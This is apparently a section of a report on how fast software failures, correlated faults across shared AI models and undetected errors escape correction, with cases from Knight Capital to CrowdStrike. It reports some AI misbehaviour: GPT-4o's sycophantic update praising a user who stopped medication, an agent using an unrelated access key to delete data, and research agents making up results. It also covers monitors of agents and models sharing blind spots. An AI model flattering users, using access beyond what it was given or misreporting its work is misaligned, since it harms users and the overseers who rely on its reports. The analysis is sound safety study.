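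Exponential damage is also easy to miss at first. If an alarm sounds when the program has reached 1,024 computers, staff may think they have caught it early, but if they need another five minutes to decide and act, it will have reached a million. In practice, growth slows as the program runs out of computers to reach. Engineers can therefore divide a network into sections beforehand to limit the damage even if nobody responds in time.

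Both formulas assume that the damage ends when somebody stops the system. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down within seconds but the core melted later. After the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update in July 2024, staff around the world still had to repair crashed computers.

### Three software failures

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official report by the staffs of the two main US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traced this "flash crash" to a large automated sale of futures contracts tied to an index of US shares. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), called it astonishing that a $4.1 billion sale could cause such chaos.

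The explanation is a feedback loop. The seller's program set its selling speed according to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down about 9 percent. The fall in the futures market ended after an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

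Nobody has a single figure for the loss, because most prices recovered and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. US authorities later prosecuted a British trader who had placed large orders that day without intending to complete them. Researchers disagree about how much he contributed, but any manipulation came from him, not from the software.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had a more expensive accident on 1 August 2012. According to Feldman's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still had old code that split a customer's order into smaller ones. This code was supposed to stop once the order was filled, but programmers had moved the part that counted the shares filled and never retested the code. When customers' orders reached this server, it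 sent out smaller orders without stopping.

Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, it made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so at that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million.

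Knight could have detected the fault before it lost any money. Its computers emailed staff about an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alarms and did not act on them, according to Advisor.ca, a Canadian financial news site. Once the losses began, staff guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then started running the old code too. The trading ended when staff disconnected the system from the market.

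The third failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, when computers could no longer find a large database run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two copies of a program that updated the database's internet addresses interfered with each other. One copy was running unusually late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other copy was clearing out old lists and deleted the one now in use. This left the database with no addresses, and the program could not repair the damage. The accident depended on a safety measure, because AWS ran several copies to keep the updates going if one failed.

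Engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after about two and a half hours. But the disruption continued for another 12 hours. A system that managed AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them, and it had so many to reconnect that its attempts expired before they finished. AWS had no procedure for this, so engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted some machines. Later, automatic health checks began taking working equipment out of service because some new servers did not yet have full network connections. The engineers had to turn off part of this safety system to get the equipment back.

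The outage took down Amazon's own streaming services and left the messaging app Signal unavailable for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. AWS's account gives no figure for the loss. AWS switched off the faulty program worldwide pending a fix, and said it would limit how much capacity the health checks could remove.

None of this software resisted correction. AWS's engineers identified the original fault within an hour and had full control over their machines, yet more than four fifths of the disruption came after they had fixed it.

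### Whether organisations can run such systems safely

Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. These "high-reliability" organisations put safety first, rehearse emergencies constantly and let people on the spot make decisions, so even a junior sailor on a carrier can stop a landing.

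This last habit addresses a dilemma that Perrow thought nearly impossible to solve. A tightly coupled system needs somebody at the top to make fast decisions that everyone follows, but when a system is complex, only the people closest to a fault may understand it, so they need freedom to act. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises the high-reliability answer, which is to centralise goals and training but leave decisions to the people doing the work.

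In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. He found that Perrow's theory explained the near misses better, even though no American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, a record that seemed to favour high-reliability theory. The organisations involved often failed to learn from accidents, and pressure for results and the interests of particular groups took priority over safety. Sagan later argued that backups can do more harm than good, partly because people take less care, or run a system harder, when they think a backup will catch their mistakes.

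Sagan's evidence shows that the safeguards were weaker than they looked, but it doesn't show that a nuclear explosion was bound to happen. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy describe, point out that an accident may be inevitable in theory but take far longer to happen than anyone will run the system. If a plant has one such accident every 10,000 years on average, its operators can reasonably ignore the risk, but a thousand independent plants with the same risk would have an accident about every ten years.

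They also think both theories can describe the same organisation at different times. A well-trained crew may be highly reliable at first, but after years without an accident, its members take shortcuts and work more independently. When an emergency then requires them to work closely together again, they can't.

*Beyond Normal Accidents* criticises both schools. It argues that following some of the high-reliability advice could cause accidents, and that Perrow was too pessimistic about what engineers can do. Perrow himself concedes in his encyclopedia article that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become simpler or looser over time. Air traffic control, for example, became safer when new technology let controllers separate aircraft into narrow lanes.

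### How circuit breakers loosen coupling

Stock exchanges loosen coupling with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. The US had a market-wide breaker during the 2010 flash crash, but prices did not fall far enough to trigger it. Regulators added pauses for individual shares a few weeks later. Since 2013, US exchanges have stopped all share trading for 15 minutes if a leading index falls 7 percent, except late in the trading day. This happened four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the spread of COVID-19.

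A pause can begin before anyone understands the problem. It gives people time to find out whether the cause is bad news or a faulty program, and it breaks feedback loops in which one program's sales cause another's. In the formula, it reduces the rate of damage to nearly zero while people decide what to do.

But a breaker responds only to what it measures, so one triggered by share prices may not trip when a single firm is losing $10 million a minute. After the Knight accident, the SEC faulted the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving its system with those coming in. The law firm WilmerHale's note *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advises trading firms to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

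Circuit breakers can also create new failures of the kind Perrow warned about. China introduced one for its stock markets on 4 January 2016 and suspended it the same week, after trading had stopped early on two days. Critics thought the breaker had encouraged investors to sell quickly before a halt could lock them in.

### Whether AI agents speed up damage or correction

In 2018 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI and argued that governments should prepare for "normal" AI accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy expect such accidents to become more common as AI takes on a wider role, because operators will find the systems harder to understand. They looked at 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in only eight. The AI itself could count as the malicious party in only two, one of which involved a video game.

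An older example of complex failure without motives comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers built controllers that adjusted themselves to the machinery they ran. Some worked well for a long time, suddenly began to swing back and forth, and then settled down again. During the quiet period, the controller received too little varied information to keep its settings accurate, so they slowly drifted, though an operator would have seen no reason to worry. The swings then provided the information the controller needed to recover.

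AI agents can add complexity by connecting things that their designers kept apart. The PocketOS agent did this when it used an access key from an unrelated file. That accident, like Three Mile Island, happened only because several small failures coincided. The coupling was tight because the hosting company's system carried out the deletion at once, and the company later loosened it by adding a delay.

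Agents may also loosen coupling in some ways. Perrow counts alternative methods and easy substitutions as signs of a loosely coupled system, and an agent can often find another way to do a job when the usual one fails. Knight's router, by contrast, could only keep sending orders. But an agent that improvises is harder to predict, so it may reduce coupling while adding complexity.

AI can speed up the response as well as the damage. Suppose an agent makes 100 faulty transactions a second, and a monitoring program detects them after two seconds and cuts off the agent one second later. The agent has then made 300 faulty transactions, instead of the 30,000 it would have made in five minutes. If the monitor has to wait another 90 seconds for a person's permission, the total rises to 9,300. A company that wants the full benefit of a fast monitor therefore has to let it act without permission.

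The monitor will then sometimes stop a system that is working properly. If it checks once a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, it will stop the system about 32 times a year. Staff may tolerate this if each stop lasts a few seconds, but they will probably turn the monitor off if each recovery takes an afternoon. AWS's health checks caused a similar problem when they removed equipment that was working.

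AI tools that explain a failure could shorten the time people need to decide. But Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a system is harder to fix when it gives a misleading explanation than when it reports only that something is wrong. They compare this with Three Mile Island, where conflicting gauges confused the operators.

It isn't clear whether AI will speed up damage more than correction. Companies tighten coupling when they remove delays and human checks to save time, and they can reverse this if they accept working more slowly. Fast monitors are most useful when stopping a system is safe, because they can act before anybody has found the cause. A monitor could have disconnected Knight's router within seconds without identifying the fault. At Three Mile Island, the operators still had to work out where the water was going after the reactor had shut down.

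## When many copies of an AI model fail together

A correlated failure is one in which many deployments fail together because they share a model, training data, a supplier or some other cause. Knight Capital's faulty code ran on only one company's servers, so other firms could carry on trading. If they had all bought the same code from the same supplier, they might all have lost control of their orders on the same morning. Carlsmith worried about many AI systems seeking power at the same time, but systems without persistent goals can also fail together.

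### Why copies share faults

When a thousand hospitals use the same AI model, they all depend on the same numbers, which the developer set during training. If the model confuses two drugs with similar names, every hospital has that fault. A patient who goes to another hospital for a second opinion may get the same mistake.

Copies of a model fail together mainly when their errors are consistent. If a model deletes the wrong file at random once in every 100 runs, its copies in a thousand offices will do so at different times. If it deletes the wrong file whenever the date is 29 February, they will all do it on the same day.

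Sharing a system makes failures cluster without changing their average number. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1 percent chance of losing its records system on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals lose their systems on a typical day, and more than 30 almost never do. If the hospitals share one system, all 1,000 lose it about once every 100 days, and none do on the other 99. The average is ten a day in both cases, but when the failures are independent, a hospital that loses its system can send patients to neighbours that still have theirs.

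Models from different companies may also share faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to write and test software, points out that companies train on overlapping public text, build on the same base models and use the same tests. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews research on why different models' outputs resemble each other. Researchers have most consistently blamed this loss of variety on post-training, the stage at which developers turn a general predictor of text into an assistant. Training on text that other models wrote reduces variety further.

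### The common-cause formula

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with pumps and valves that were supposed to back each other up. If three independent checks each fail 1 percent of the time, all three fail together once in a million cases (0.01³). In the 1970s the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple correction, the beta-factor model, for failures with a common cause:

P(all fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

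Here q is the chance that one check fails, n is the number of checks, and β is the share of failures whose cause disables every check at once. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause,

P(all fail) ≈ 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. Joint failure is a thousand times as likely as it would be with independent checks, even though 90 percent of failures still have separate causes.

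Adding more checks barely helps, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the first term. Even with ten checks, all of them would fail about once in a thousand cases. To reduce the risk further, engineers have to make each check more reliable or find out what the checks share, such as a power supply, a maintenance crew or an AI model.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if all the plants are alike. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

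In their mathematical model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

If two firms use the same algorithm to rank candidates and it underrates the best one, both may miss her, whereas a separate evaluator might have noticed her. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but both would do better if neither used it. In one example with three candidates, the firms' hires are worth about 4 percent less than if both had used human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates,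 each firm loses about 0.2 percent. If the algorithm is accurate enough, its accuracy outweighs the effect, and under one standard model of ranking errors, the effect doesn't occur.

Later theoretical work is also fairly reassuring about average outcomes. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) observes that firms could share a system that combines many separate estimates. In its simulations, such a system worked slightly better than each firm using a different algorithm, and both worked better than a single shared algorithm.

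A good average can hide people who lose every time. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied people whom every system fails, such as a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. They measured how far systems fail the same people with a ratio:

Homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

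Suppose two lenders' programs each wrongly refuse 10 percent of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly refuse the same 1 percent of applicants. If both actually refuse the same 4 percent, four times as many, the score is 4.

The researchers trained models on German credit records and US census data to make several predictions about each person, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. Some sets of models learned from the same records, while others learned from different records from the same source. The models that shared records generally failed more of the same people, although there were exceptions. Accuracy was nearly identical in both cases, so a company that checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

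Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. The researchers built some image classifiers on CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images and text, and trained others from scratch on photographs of celebrities. To their surprise, the classifiers built on CLIP were less likely than the others to fail the same people. The researchers suggest that CLIP's broader training may have kept these classifiers from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs. A shared component can therefore reduce shared failures if it is better than what people would have built separately.

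### How alike different models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison. It uses two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

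When two models in the smaller group were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. When one model from Google and another from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99 percent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

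Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. But some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable. When each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from.

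Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure adjusts for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. This is a problem for companies that use one AI model to check another, and it is separate from AI graders' tendency to score similar models higher.

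The results depend on what counts as independence. Two students who fail the same three exam questions may have copied from each other, or the questions may just have been hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data, allowing for how hard each question was and how appealing each wrong answer was. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than expected.

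But a researcher can judge difficulty only by seeing which questions models get wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. Jo and colleagues found little excess agreement when they examined OpenAI's models alone, and more when they added other companies' models to the comparison. They conclude that the data can't show which explanation is right.

Joint failure is equally bad for someone relying on several models to catch each other's mistakes, whether the models share a blind spot or the question is too hard for current AI. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because more varied training might remove a shared blind spot but may not help much with a question that is too hard.

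### How much a second model adds

If the errors of N estimates all have the same correlation r with one another, averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging

N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)r]

independent estimates would. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured these correlations on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, and answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59. By the formula, 30 answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models are worth about 1.65. Using different models helps, but at this correlation no number of them would be worth two independent ones.

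Forecasts by large commercial models are even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between people's forecasting errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, compared with about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2.

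Some pairs of models are much less correlated on some tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.90 between eight models' deviations on 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's. In the forecasting study, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. So even if two models fail independently on someone else's test, a company can't assume they will do so on its own work.

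Even if a company measures the correlation between each pair of models, it may underestimate how often all of them fail together. Suppose one model fails when a coin lands heads, and a second fails when another coin does. If a third model fails when the coins differ, the three never all fail at once. If it fails when the coins match, all three fail together a quarter of the time. In both cases, every pair of models looks independent.

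In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them got the same 17 problems wrong, or about 5 percent, while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2 percent. A few mistakes in the answer key would change the 5 percent figure considerably, because there are only 17 such problems. But if all the models really are wrong on a problem, no method of choosing among their answers can help.

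### Whether safety techniques share weaknesses

Developers try to make AI systems safe with several techniques, on the theory that one will work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that this works only if the techniques don't all fail under the same conditions.

To see how much real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that might make them fail. They judged that three techniques compatible with today's usual training methods share five of these weaknesses. One technique trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings by an AI system, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three may fail if:

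- AI becomes much more capable, or does so very suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Of the five shared weaknesses, only pretence requires the system to have an aim that lasts beyond its current task, so the other four could remain in systems without persistent goals. Dung and Mai based this comparison on their judgement rather than on experiments, and they describe it as exploratory. They also found that some techniques seem to complement one another. Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, might expose pretence, while methods that change a model's internal representations might prevent several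 failures that debate cannot.

### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company often sends out small files that describe new kinds of attack.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file that required 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Trying to read the twenty-first took the program outside the memory it was permitted to read, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had been harmless for months because earlier files had not used the twenty-first piece. The company's automatic checker missed it because the checker and the file shared the mistaken assumption that Falcon supplied 21 pieces, which is a common cause in the terms of the formula.

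CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included many that airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services relied on.

The corrected file was available online, but many computers crashed on every restart before they could download it. Staff had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If a disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, which some companies had stored on servers that had crashed too. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours of work.

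After six days, CrowdStrike reported that over 97 percent of its Windows installations were back online. Delta Air Lines, which had more trouble recovering than its competitors, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Like the Viking update, the faulty file had blocked the route engineers would normally have used to send a repair.

### The GPT-4o rollback

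On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and congratulating someone who said they had stopped taking their medication.

OpenAI later explained that it had changed the training to give more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This had probably weakened another part of the training that kept flattery in check. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

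OpenAI could repair every copy because it controlled the computers the model ran on, it had kept the old version, and the fault didn't interfere with updates. Users didn't have to do anything. But the rollback couldn't reverse decisions that people had already made on the model's advice.

### When sharing makes correction easier

Sharing a model spreads an error to every copy, but it can also help people discover the error and repair every copy at once. Suppose 1,000 clinics each handle 100 cases a day, and a fault in their software harms one patient in every 10,000. Staff need to see five harmed patients before they recognise a pattern. (All the figures are invented.)

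If each clinic has different software with a different fault, each clinic will take about 500 days to notice its fault. By then, 5,000 patients will have been harmed across all the clinics. If the clinics share software and pool their reports, they will see ten harmed patients a day and recognise the problem within half a day, after five patients have been harmed. The supplier can then fix the fault everywhere. But if the clinics share software without pooling their reports, 5,000 patients will be harmed, just as with separate software.

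Sharing one model therefore works best when a fault appears gradually, people report it to someone who can act, and that person can recall or update every copy. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't do this for other people's copies. Customers may also retrain their copies in ways that make a shared fix unsuitable.

Sharing a model is dangerous when every copy fails before anyone can respond, when the fault blocks its own repair, or when the damage can't be undone. It is also dangerous when people need working systems to cover for broken ones, as when hospitals take each other's patients. This weakens the second-chances argument where it matters most, because sharing a model helps mainly with failures that society would probably survive anyway.

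### Whether diversity is a good remedy

The obvious remedy is to use several different models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes two experiments with AI-written programs. In one, a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, combining models also helped, but less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

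A vote can also do worse than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so on about 14 percent, the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given.

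The beta-factor model can be used to weigh the accuracy of individual models against their tendency to fail together. Suppose three copies of a good model each miss 1 percent of dangerous errors, and half of these misses have a shared cause. About 0.5 percent of dangerous errors will get past all three. If a company replaces the copies with three different models that each miss 2 percent, but only a fifth of their misses have a shared cause, about 0.4 percent will get past all three, a slight improvement. If the different models each miss 3 percent, the figure is 0.6 percent, and the company would have been better off with the copies.

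A company with three suppliers also has three sets of faults to find and repair, and somebody has to decide what to do when the models disagree. This extra work is easiest to justify when a joint failure would be disastrous. A check that uses different information or doesn't involve AI may be more valuable than another model, just as the radar stations were more useful than a second screen during the false missile alarms.

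A cheaper option is to have customers run different versions of the same product for a while. After the crash, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. If it had sent the faulty file to 1 percent of its customers' computers first and then stopped, it would have crashed roughly 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

Releasing a model to a few customers first works only if people recognise the fault at that stage. OpenAI tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on a small group of users before the full release, and those users seemed to like it.

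## Undetected errors in AI-produced code, science and analysis

Users publicly reported GPT-4o's flattery within days of its full release. Errors in software and research can go undetected for much longer because few people look for them.

A latent error is an unnoticed fault in code, data or a conclusion. People cannot correct it until someone finds it. An AI system without persistent goals has no reason to hide the error but may not recognise it.

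### How undetected errors build up

If new errors arrive at a steady rate, the number waiting for discovery eventually settles at

Latent errors = new errors per month × average months to discovery.

Suppose the programmers at a large organisation introduce ten serious faults a month and find each one after 24 months on average. At any time, 240 faults are undetected. If AI helps them write three times as much code of the same quality, and they find faults no faster, the number of undetected faults rises to 30 × 24, or 720. To bring it back to 240, they would have to find each fault in eight months on average.

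The number of undetected faults rises gradually, so the increase is easy to miss. Suppose every fault has a one-in-24 chance of discovery each month. In the first month after output triples, staff still find only about ten faults, although there are 30 new ones. A year later they find about 18 a month, and about 430 remain undetected. Managers who count only the faults that staff find will think at first that the extra output has not added any.

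AI could also reduce the number of undetected errors if it makes fewer serious errors than people do or helps people find them sooner. But people were slow to find errors long before AI wrote code.

### Ordinary errors that lasted for years

OpenSSL is software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. In March 2012 its developers released a version that let one computer check that another was still connected by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, which the code did not check. Anyone could send a single word, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and receive the word plus whatever came next in the other computer's memory, which might include passwords. A second programmer had reviewed the code and missed the flaw, now known as Heartbleed. It lasted about two years before researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently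 found it.

The Log4Shell vulnerability existed for more than eight years before an engineer at Alibaba reported it in November 2021. It was in Log4j, a component that many programs use to record events. In 2013, Log4j's developers let it look up extra information at an address contained in the text it was recording. An attacker could therefore make a program fetch and run the attacker's code by typing the right address into a chat box.

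These cases are famous because they were serious, but long delays are common. Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) estimated that security flaws in 11 large open-source projects stayed in the code for more than four years on average.

Scientists have had similar trouble with Excel, which turns the name of the gene SEPT2 into the date 2 September, a problem biologists first reported in 2004. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) examined 3,597 papers that came with Excel gene lists and found corrupted names in 704 of them, or 19.6 percent. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) repeated the search on papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 30.9 percent. The second figure is higher partly because the software used also caught names that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers, but the study found no sign that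 the 2016 warning had reduced the errors.

In 2020 the committee that names human genes renamed those that spreadsheets were converting to dates, so SEPT2 is now SEPTIN2. *Gene Updater*, a paper about a tool for repairing the names, still found date errors in 28 of 81 files from June 2022. A corrupted name seldom overturns a paper's conclusions, but the case shows that scientists can know about a type of error for years and still miss it in their own files.

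### AI-written code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company roughly reached that goal in April 2026, when it labelled about 90 percent of its changes as AI-written.

The company now makes 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people review them. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. For every 100 changes the company made in early 2025, about 11 had no human reviewer. It now makes 310 in the same time, and about 99 have none. People comment on more changes than before (about 65, up from 39), but they approve many others without commenting.

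Despite this, the share of changes that the company reversed fell slightly. AI-written changes also did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes by the same developer in the next 14 days.

He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is good evidence against that, but much weaker evidence against latent errors. If faults take an average of 24 months to find, and the chance of finding each one is constant over time, only about 2 percent are found within 14 days. The share of AI-written changes rose fastest after November 2025, so many of these changes were only a few months old when the study ended. Teams also reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, which is less likely if nobody has read the change.

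At April 2026 usage levels, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many changes of all kinds. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixed bugs were old or new.

Direct tests of the code give less reassuring results. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 short programming tasks, and 45 percent of the results contained a known type of security flaw. Newer and larger models were better at writing working code but no better at making it secure. That year, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere built a harder test, SusVibes, from 200 real requests for new software features. One leading agent wrote working code for 61 percent of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only about 10 percent.

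Neither figure is a fair estimate for everyday programming. Veracode sells security testing, and SusVibes uses only requests where human programmers had once introduced a vulnerability. Both figures also predate the 2026 models. But they show why a company can be satisfied with code that contains serious flaws, since its customers will notice a missing feature long before a missing security check.

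### References and AI-run research

An invented reference should be one of the easiest errors to find, because anyone can search for the title. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero had checked more than 4,800 papers, so about 1 percent were affected.

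Citations to nonexistent papers are rarer in medicine but growing quickly. A letter to *The Lancet*, summarised in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent paper in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread.

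An invented reference may not affect a paper's result, but it shows that the authors and reviewers failed to do a check that takes a minute, so they may also have missed errors that take a week to find. Looking up each reference also does not reveal papers that were left out. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes an AI-written review that seemed competent at first but had omitted eleven of the papers the researchers had assigned.

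*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) points out that reviewers used to treat clear and thorough writing as a sign of careful work. Because AI can now write clearly and at length about anything, the paper recommends that reviewers mostly ignore the writing.

AI agents can also carry out the research itself. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 to spend on AI models. The people who had written the original papers then graded the results and firmly rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they drew broad conclusions from small, artificial or hand-picked sets of data. (Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that there will be second chances, both worked on the study.)

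The agents were better at detecting errors than at correcting them. AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Assistant agents made up or misreported a result five times, and the lead agent caught all five because the researchers had told it to double-check. The researchers found these cases in the agents' records, so the count would leave out any invented result that neither they nor the lead agent noticed.

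The human graders in this study had spent months on the same questions, while a conference reviewer may have only a few hours. Reviewers also often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

AI reviewers can make up for some of the missing time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Criticisms that only the AI reviewers raised were correct 81.8 percent of the time. But pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for pairs of people, so each extra AI reviewer adds less. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at another AI conference, where 53.9 percent of respondents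 found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4 percent thought they missed points a human would probably have caught.

### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. They came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that some of the rest might contain errors.

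OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on it. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

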